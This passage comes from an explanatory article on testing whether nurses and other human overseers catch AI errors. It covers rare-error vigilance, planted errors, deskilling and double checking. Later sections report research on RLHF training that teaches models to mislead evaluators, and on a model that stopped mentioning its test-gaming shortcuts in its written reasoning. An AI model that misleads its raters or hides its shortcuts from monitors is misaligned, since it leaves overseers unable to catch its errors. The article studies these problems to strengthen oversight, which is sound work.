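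Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are usually told they were right to report nothing, so they learn to expect nothing. Nurses seldom learn whether a reply they approved was safe, so these laboratory experiments may overstate the effect at the clinic. The clinic's study should give no feedback until the end.

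Overseers may also miss errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If nurses' minds wander too, a brisk 80-minute session will greatly understate how often they miss errors.

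Some misses are slips that happen in easy searches because people get used to answering "no target" and do it too fast. Chen and Howe explain that letting people correct their last answer can remove these slips. It doesn't help in harder searches. If the clinic's real inbox lets nurses recall a reply for a minute after sending it, the test version should too.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

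The best evidence that rarity affects experts at work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. They spread the insertions over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each radiologist saw about eight of the inserted cases, and nobody reported recognising one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

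| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight by at least one, so the cancers were visible to an expert who expected to see some.

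The radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic, so a higher threshold alone doesn't explain the result. From these figures, d′ is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. This calculation is rough because it treats many radiologists as one.

The experiment changed the setting as well as the frequency, so its result could have other explanations. Evans and colleagues say the ideal comparison is impossible. If half of the women in a screening clinic appeared to have cancer, radiologists would immediately know something was wrong, and a laboratory study with cancer in 1% of cases would require thousands of normal mammograms. The researchers add that radiologists were presumably more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. For the invented clinic it hardly matters whether rarity or the laboratory was responsible,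 because its study would differ from daily work in both ways.

### When a laboratory makes people look worse

In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms significantly better in the clinic than when they reread the same ones in a laboratory. They also differed less from each other in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, offer a likely reason. The radiologists in that experiment could use computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except in one condition where they withheld the women's earlier mammograms. Ten experts each reread 200 examinations from their own past work. A reader's overall accuracy differed significantly between the clinic and the test in 4 of 15 comparisons, and it was higher in the test each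 time. The test results matched the clinical reports least well when the earlier mammograms were missing.

Part of that improvement may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed for each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical detection rate for those cases at about half. A reader who normally finds 80% of cancers would probably do better than that on a second reading under any conditions.

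A laboratory test can understate how well nurses catch errors, so the clinic should give them everything they have at work, including old messages, the full record and a colleague to ask. The remaining differences between the test and real work will then mostly make the measured catch rate too high.

### Checking pays less as the AI improves

People might check less when errors are rare, even if their attention doesn't drift, because checking takes effort and rarely finds anything. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that an organisation must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. At some point, a rational manager might drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

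Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a worker should check if she wants to minimise the total time that a task costs, including the time that missed errors cost later. If a draft contains an error, the chance that she still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, and D the extra minutes lost when an error gets out instead of being fixed in time. She should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute on average, which gives:

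V = κ × ln(qD ÷ κ)

If q is below κ ÷ D, she shouldn't check at all. Otherwise, her catch rate is 1 − κ ÷ (qD).

Suppose a nurse in the invented clinic needs a minute on average to find an error and considers missing one as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The table shows what she should do in each setting.

| Error rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Share of all replies that go out wrong |
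|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (study) | 5.3 minutes | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 200 (work) | 1.6 minutes | 80% | 0.1% |

The nurse is equally skilled and conscientious in both rows, but she has less reason to keep looking when errors are rare. The model also implies, as the last column shows, that a better AI system saves her time without making the replies safer, until it is so good that she should stop checking. A real nurse doesn't do this calculation and may not know the error rate. She may also care less about a missed error when the patient is fictional, or more if she worries about looking incompetent in front of an observer.

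Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers rather than people. A model checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, and its instructions set a penalty for each check and for each error that got through. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more. When he told it that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true rate was 30%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference.

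These reviewers were following costs given in their instructions, so we can't infer anything about nurses from the numbers. But the experiment suggests that study participants need the same training as the real staff and the same information about the AI system's accuracy. If a clinic tells employees that its system is "99.5% accurate" but warns study participants to expect mistakes, the study will measure the wrong catch rate.

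### The price of realistic rarity

At the clinic's real error rate, each nurse would need about 53 hours, or seven full shifts, to encounter eight errors, and 15 nurses would need about 800 hours in total. The clinic has several options that take less time.

| Design | Drafts per nurse | Total time for checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors per nurse at 1 in 200 | 1,600 | 800 hours (15 nurses) | Cost |
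| 1 error per nurse at 1 in 200 | 200 | 100 hours (15 nurses) | Only 15 results |
| 4 errors per nurse, with groups at 1 in 5, 1 in 20 and 1 in 80 | 20, 80 or 320 | 210 hours (45 nurses) | The clinic has to extrapolate. |
| 8 errors per nurse at 1 in 20 | 160 | 80 hours (15 nurses) | Errors are still ten times too common. |

Showing each nurse a single error is the most realistic of the cheap designs, because she can't learn from earlier planted errors that more are coming. But 15 nurses then give only 15 results, so if 12 of them catch their error, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. With eight kinds of error to test, only about two nurses would see each kind.

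Using several error rates lets the clinic estimate how the catch rate changes as errors become rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often people found it, so each time an item became rarer by the same factor, detection fell by about the same number of percentage points. If the three groups of nurses catch 80%, 72% and 64% of errors, the catch rate falls by 8 points each time errors become four times rarer, and at 1 in 200 it would be about 59%. However, the same pattern may not hold for rarer errors. Even with 15 nurses in each group, chance alone could make the estimate about 19 points too high or too low, and that design needs 45 nurses when the clinic employs only 25.

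Filler tasks can make the session more like a shift. Between drafts, nurses could answer calls from an actor or book appointments. This restores the interruptions and makes errors rarer per hour, but not per draft. To make them rarer per draft, the clinic could add many correct drafts that take only seconds to read, such as appointment confirmations, but nurses would soon notice that these are always correct and save their attention for the longer ones.

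Withholding the number of errors from the nurses takes no extra effort, and Soh and colleagues did the same with their readers. It works only for a while, because a nurse who has found three dangerous replies in an hour will expect more. Researchers can check for this by giving each nurse the errors in a different random order and comparing the catch rate for the first error with the rate for later ones. If nurses catch 60% of first errors and 85% of the rest, the test is making them more vigilant, and 60% is the better estimate of their catch rate in normal work.

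For the invented clinic, the last design in the table is a reasonable compromise. Each nurse spends a full shift on 160 drafts, with phone calls in between, and the first 40 drafts contain no planted errors. The measured catch rate will probably still be too high. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists found 88% of cancers in the laboratory but 70% in the clinic, a drop of about a fifth. If the nurses' catch rate fell by the same proportion, 75% in the study would become 60% at work, and at that rate AI drafts are no safer than replies the nurses write themselves.

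To allow for this, the clinic could decide before the study that the lower limit of the catch rate must exceed 75% instead of 60%. With the variation assumed earlier, the nurses would need to catch about 104 of the 120 errors instead of 90. Borrowing a correction from mammography is crude, but it is better than assuming that no correction is necessary.

### A failure simulated without its alarms

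A test can also simulate an error realistically but leave out everything that would accompany it. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a mistaken activation. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

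In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator but reproduced only the unwanted movement of the nose, not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off other cockpit alerts, so the crews had to make sense of several symptoms at once.

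Testing nurses with a single wrong dose in an otherwise normal inbox could mislead the invented clinic in a similar way. If the AI system lost its connection to the prescription records, a nurse might receive ten wrong doses in an hour, along with a frozen screen and worried calls from the pharmacy. The commotion might make the first wrong dose easier to notice, or leave her too busy to read the tenth. The clinic should include at least one scenario that begins with the fault and reproduces all its effects.

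### Planting errors in live work

If a simulation can't be realistic enough, researchers can test people while they do their actual jobs. The FDA recommends actual-use testing when simulated methods are inadequate. For example, results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room might not apply in a patient's house. Simulated tests should come first, to make sure the device is safe enough to try, and the actual-use test should interfere with users as little as possible.

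The invented clinic could begin with a trial month in which a second clinician rereads every reply before it goes out. Rereading about 830 drafts would take about 28 hours, but the AI system itself would have made only about four serious errors in them. To get more data, the clinic would have to plant errors in the live inbox.

Airports already test their screeners during real work. Becker and colleagues describe threat image projection, a system many countries require, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was fictitious. In the US, screeners who score below the standard in a given month must take remedial training.

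The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has suggested "mystery shopping" to test people who review AI decisions. An organisation feeds the AI system deliberately misleading data and checks whether the reviewer disagrees with the output. The AI system itself produces the error, so it should look natural. But the organisation can't be sure what the system will output, so someone has to confirm that the output is wrong before the reviewer sees it.

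Planted errors can also change the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, to a block of 250. In a later experiment, the improvement depended on how often the added displays contained the same letter as the real target. A clinic that plants only wrong doses may therefore make its nurses better at finding wrong doses but little better at finding missed signs of a stroke.

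People can also become more vigilant without getting better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe added known targets to a simulated screening task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. The benefit may not last once the extra targets stop. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that airport screeners found more banned items when these were common, and that the improvement carried over when they became rare again, but Chen and Howe note that such effects fade within a few dozen trials.

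The clinic should therefore decide whether it is planting errors to measure vigilance or to improve it. If the goal is to measure it, planted errors have to stay rare. If each of the 25 nurses gets one planted error every three months, the clinic collects 100 results a year, and the share of drafts with a serious error rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The cases that Evans and colleagues planted also roughly tripled the frequency of cancer in their study.

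### Withdrawal, consent and trust

A planted error must never reach a patient. Evans and colleagues gave every inserted mammogram a fictitious name and number and blocked it from any official report. Radiologists learned that a case was fake only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, which is when a real patient would have been called back.

The clinic can use fictional patients in the same way. If it altered a draft to a real patient and the software failed to hold the reply, the patient would receive a dangerous dose. A fictional patient has no address, so the same failure would harm nobody. The nurse might also phone a doctor or order an urgent blood test, so the clinic has to intercept whatever else she does. It should reveal the planted error as soon as she takes such a step, and plant no errors on days when it is short of staff. If overseers work with AI agents whose mistakes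 can't be undone, such as deleting customer records, their tests should stay in a simulation.

Staff can consent to a programme of planted errors without knowing when the errors will appear. All 14 radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues gave written consent beforehand, and an ethics board approved the study. They still missed 30% of the inserted cancers, so knowing about the programme didn't keep them on guard for nine months. Chen and Howe went further and told their participants why they had added targets, reasoning that a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. The FDA advises manufacturers to consult an ethics board about consent and privacy in actual-use tests.

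Consent means less when an employer asks for it. A nurse may find it hard to refuse, and she may reasonably fear that a miss will end up in her personnel file. The clinic could have outside researchers keep the individual results, and it could promise in writing that managers will see only totals. Airports use individual scores to decide who needs retraining, which is defensible for a permanent monitoring programme. But a validation study is meant to find out whether the arrangement works, and nurses who feel threatened may check more carefully than usual or hide their doubts in the interviews.

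Planted errors can also create a new danger. A nurse who sees a bizarre draft might think it is probably a test and put off phoning the doctor. The clinic should tell nurses to treat every draft as real, and record how often they say afterwards that they suspected an error was planted. If nurses suspect this of genuine errors, the programme is doing harm and the clinic should stop it.

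## What validation studies miss

A clinic could recruit the right nurses, plant well-chosen errors in a realistic inbox, and still approve an oversight arrangement that lets too many errors through a year later. The people who design the study won't anticipate every error the AI can make. Other problems arise only after the study, for example when managers set new targets or the AI company changes how it trains the model.

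### Failures that nobody listed

Researchers can plant only the errors they have thought of. The clinic's eight errors cover wrong doses, missed warning signs and mix-ups between patients. If the AI system sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates a message from Portuguese, no nurse in the study will see a draft with that error.

Medical devices often turn out to have problems after they reach the market. In its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the FDA counted about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls for infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. The causes included confusing user interfaces, software faults and mechanical faults. These pumps predate the FDA's 2016 recommendations on validation studies, so the figures can't show how many use errors current studies miss.

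Different teams also find different problems in the same product. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation*, Molich, Ede and colleagues (2004) had nine teams independently evaluate Hotmail, Microsoft's web email service. The teams reported 310 different problems, and 75% appeared in only one team's report. The teams chose their own methods, which explains part of the difference. But in *The Evaluator Effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) reviewed studies in which people evaluated the same system with the same method, and the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across studies.

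The clinic's catch rate is fairly safe from this effect, because the researchers write down in advance what each final reply must contain. The list of errors to plant depends much more on who draws it up, so two teams could do the risk analysis separately and compare results. Suppose the first team lists 20 kinds of dangerous AI error, the second lists 15, and 10 kinds appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the errors on the first team's list. If it has also found half of all the errors that exist, the total is 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious errors.

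Some of the errors missing from the study will appear only in daily work. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls for ways to report AI errors, such as missed polyps, without adding much to clinicians' work. The clinic could put a "report this draft" button next to the hold button. Nurses can report only what they notice, though, so a second clinician should also reread a random sample of the replies they send. Each new kind of error can then go into the next set of planted errors.

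### Trust and skill after the first months

A nurse in the study works with the AI system for one shift. A year later she has read hundreds of its drafts, and both her trust in it and her own skill may have changed.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, though one might expect it to grow with every correct draft. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without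 this feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

Five short conversations can't represent a year of work. People in a preliminary test also got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little chance of recognising bad advice. A nurse can at least open the prescription. But she seldom finds out whether a reply she approved was safe, so she may never get the evidence that would lower her trust. The clinic could tell nurses each month about the serious errors that the second clinician found in their replies. It shouldn't also confirm every correct approval, because feedback after every trial made people in visual search experiments more reluctant to report rare targets.

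Overseers' skill could decline because the AI system does the work that used to maintain it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and no longer writes any. She might lose her sense of what a contract leaves out, which she needs to catch the AI's omissions.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. The system was active only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. The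 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop may have other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The patients differed too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest doctors may move their attention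 to other parts of the examination when AI reliably does one part. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. Six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase, and all of them were still learning, which could hide a small loss.

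Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. Overseers are unlikely to benefit from this because, like the Polish doctors, they keep working with the AI. However, neither study measured how often doctors caught the AI's misses, so the effect on the catch rate is unknown.

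Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. The clinic's nurses could write a few replies from scratch each week, and the clinic could repeat the validation study after a year. Planting errors in live work would reveal only large declines. With 100 results a year, comparing the first 50 with the last 50 has about a 60% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, but only about a 20% chance for a fall to 70%.

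### Errors that training has made convincing

Developers often train language models to produce the kinds of outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training will encourage both. Overseers may then face the kinds of errors that raters failed to notice. A typical validation study would underestimate this problem because it uses errors that researchers wrote by hand, which haven't been selected for getting past raters.

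*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the idea on questions about stories and on programming tasks. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) Expert evaluators judged a model's outputs from before and after the training. On tasks that both versions got wrong, the share of outputs that evaluators accepted rose after training by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programming tasks.

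Later work cast doubt on these numbers. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The automated judge that scored the model during training never saw the story. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the researchers used a newer model and supplied the full stories, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that it was learning to mislead the judge.

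They corrected only one of the three experimental set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The risk is therefore real, but the 2024 results don't reliably show how large it is.

The clinic can check for the problem by comparing how often nurses catch planted errors with how often they catch the AI system's own. If nurses catch 85% of the wrong doses that researchers wrote and 55% of those that the AI system produced, the researchers' errors are too easy to catch. The AI system's errors should include some that reviewers found only after a slow search, since these are the most likely to be convincing.

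### Shortcuts that the AI stops mentioning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and some overseers rely on it. A developer who oversees a coding agent might read in this reasoning that the agent changed a test so that faulty code would pass. Even if she catches most such shortcuts in a validation study, her catch rate afterward depends on whether the written reasoning still reveals them.

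Google reported in October 2026 that training can make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use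 it to make any released model.

If an overseer caught every shortcut that the model mentioned and no others, her catch rate would fall from 88.8% to 63.6% between the start and the end of this run, even with no change in her skill, her training or the screen. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number she missed would rise from 11 out of 100 to 46 out of 126.

Researchers can measure how much overseers rely on the AI's written reasoning by preparing two versions of each planted shortcut, one that the reasoning mentions and one that it doesn't. If overseers catch 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the organisation should ask the developer whether anything in training puts pressure on the written reasoning, and test the overseers again when that changes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports more broadly that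 several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Errors beyond the overseer's ability

Researchers can't knowingly plant an error that neither they nor their experts would recognise. The clinic keeps an error only if two clinicians agree that the draft is wrong, so its study leaves out every error that nobody there could identify. The nurses probably catch almost none of those errors.

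Such errors may become a larger share of the total as AI improves. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading model in 2026 answers about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum piece. Exam questions differ from clinical work, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar gap in a trial of diagnostic reasoning. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. If the doctors couldn't recognise many of the model's good answers, they would probably have had trouble spotting its errors too.

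In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how doctors who are right in 80% of cases could reliably correct a system that is right in 90%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the answer depends on the doctors' catch rate, c, and their false alarm rate, f. In 100 cases, they correct 10c of the system's wrong answers and overturn 90f of its right ones. They improve on the system only if 10c is greater than 90f, so their catch rate must be more than nine times their false alarm rate. If the system were right in 99% of cases, their catch rate would have to be more than 99 times their false alarm rate.

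Researchers can test for some of these errors by using old cases in which the correct answer became known later. The clinic could take messages from patients who turned out to have a serious illness, have the AI system draft replies, and see whether nurses stop the drafts that would have delayed the diagnosis. This works even if nobody recognised the danger at the time. If nurses do badly on these cases, more training may not help, and the clinic might have to send such messages straight to a doctor.

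### Outputs with no agreed right answer

For some outputs, even waiting doesn't show whether the AI was right. Langer and colleagues point out, for example, that fairness has several definitions and that an AI system can't satisfy all of them at once.

Suppose the clinic's AI system also decided which patients get a phone call the same day. Of 100 older patients, 40 need one urgently, and of 100 younger patients, 20 do. A system that picks exactly those patients treats people with the same need the same way, but it calls older patients twice as often. To equalise the rates, it would have to leave out some urgent patients or make some unnecessary calls. A nurse who objects to the difference is right under one definition of fairness and wrong under another, so researchers can't score her objection as a catch or a false alarm.

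The clinic could adopt a written rule and plant violations of it. This would test whether nurses apply the rule, but not whether the rule is fair. Researchers could also test for unequal treatment without deciding the right answer to any single case. They would write two versions of each borderline message, changing only the patient's name to suggest a different ethnic group. The AI system would draft a reply to each version, and a nurse would see one version, chosen at random. If the final replies offer an appointment to 70% of patients in one group and 55% in the other, the nurses are letting unequal treatment through or adding to it. Detecting a difference of that size would take several hundred replies, and the result wouldn't show which patients should have got an appointment.

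### Staffing, targets and the cost of overruling the AI

The clinic can test nurses with their normal workload and authority, but managers may later change both. An AI system that saves time gives them a reason to cut staff or raise the number of replies they expect per hour. If Osmani is right about the Polish doctors, they found fewer adenomas because they had more patients, and no test of their skill before the AI was introduced would have predicted the decline.

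Penalties for overruling the AI can do similar harm. In the same Science Media Centre reaction, Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, imagines an expert having to defend a wrong decision to overrule an AI system. Agreeing with the AI could seem less risky.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. A nurse thinks a draft reply has probability p of being dangerously wrong. Holding a sound draft causes a loss of k, and sending a dangerous one causes a loss of L. Holding the draft is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)k, or equivalently if p is greater than k ÷ (k + L).

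| Whose costs | Cost of a needless hold (k) | Cost of a dangerous reply (L) | Hold the draft if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic and its patients | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| A nurse who gets the blame for 1 dangerous reply in 20 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| The same nurse with a target for replies per hour | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The figures are invented, and most nurses care about their patients as well as about avoiding blame. But a nurse can be equally good at spotting errors in all three rows and still stop far fewer in the last row. In a study where nobody counts her replies, she has no reason to raise her threshold.

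Formative studies can test this by giving half of the nurses the target that managers are considering. The clinic should write down the conditions under which the validation study's result holds, such as at most 20 drafts an hour and a doctor who answers within ten minutes. If managers exceed these limits, they can no longer rely on the measured catch rate. After the launch, the clinic can track how many drafts nurses hold. If holds drop by half after a new target while the AI system stays the same, the target is the likely cause.

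### Two overseers who miss the same errors

An organisation worried about misses may add a second overseer. The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from some systems that identify people from biometric data before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

If two nurses each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is usually more than 4% (20% of 20%), because some errors are hard for everyone. It would be 4% only if the second nurse were as likely to catch the errors the first one missed as any others.

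In the invented study, nurses missed 50% of the mix-ups between patients, which made up a quarter of all errors, and 10% of the other errors. Two nurses checking independently would both miss 25% of the mix-ups and 1% of the other errors, or 7% of all errors (0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 1%). Squaring the overall miss rate of 20% gives only 4%. The difference, 0.03, equals the variance of the miss rate between errors.

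People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague is checking too. Suppose a nurse who relies on her colleague misses 40% of ordinary errors and 75% of mix-ups. The table applies these rates to the clinic's 50 serious errors a year, assuming the same mix of errors as in the study.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| One careful nurse | 20% | 10 |
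| Two nurses, by simple multiplication | 4% | 2 |
| Two careful nurses who find the same errors hard | 7% | 3 or 4 |
| The second nurse relies on the first | 12% | 6 |
| Each nurse relies on the other | 26% | 13 |

In the last row, two nurses let through more errors than one careful nurse, at twice the cost.

A study of individual nurses already contains the data for the third row, because researchers can count, for each planted error, the pairs of nurses in which both missed it. They would have to test pairs working under the real procedure to learn whether nurses relax when they share the job. The clinic can also make the second check different from the first. A pharmacist who sees only the medication list and the final reply doesn't know what the nurse decided and may notice different errors. Software that compares the name on a test result with the name on the message would help even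 more with mix-ups, because its misses would depend little on how tired or trusting the nurses are.

### Why a failed study still counts

Most of these blind spots make an oversight arrangement look better than it is, because unlisted errors, more convincing drafts, stricter targets and fading skills all tend to lower the catch rate after the study. They therefore cast more doubt on a passing result than on a failing one.

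If the hypothetical clinic's nurses catch only 48 of the 120 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%. Even with a margin of error of 16 percentage points, that is below the 60% the clinic needs. The clinic can conclude that this arrangement isn't ready, even without knowing about every other possible error.

The nurses might improve with practice, for instance by learning which mistakes the AI system often makes. The clinic can let them practise on fictional patients and then retest them with new errors. Until they pass, the clinic has no good reason to rely on that improvement to protect real patients.
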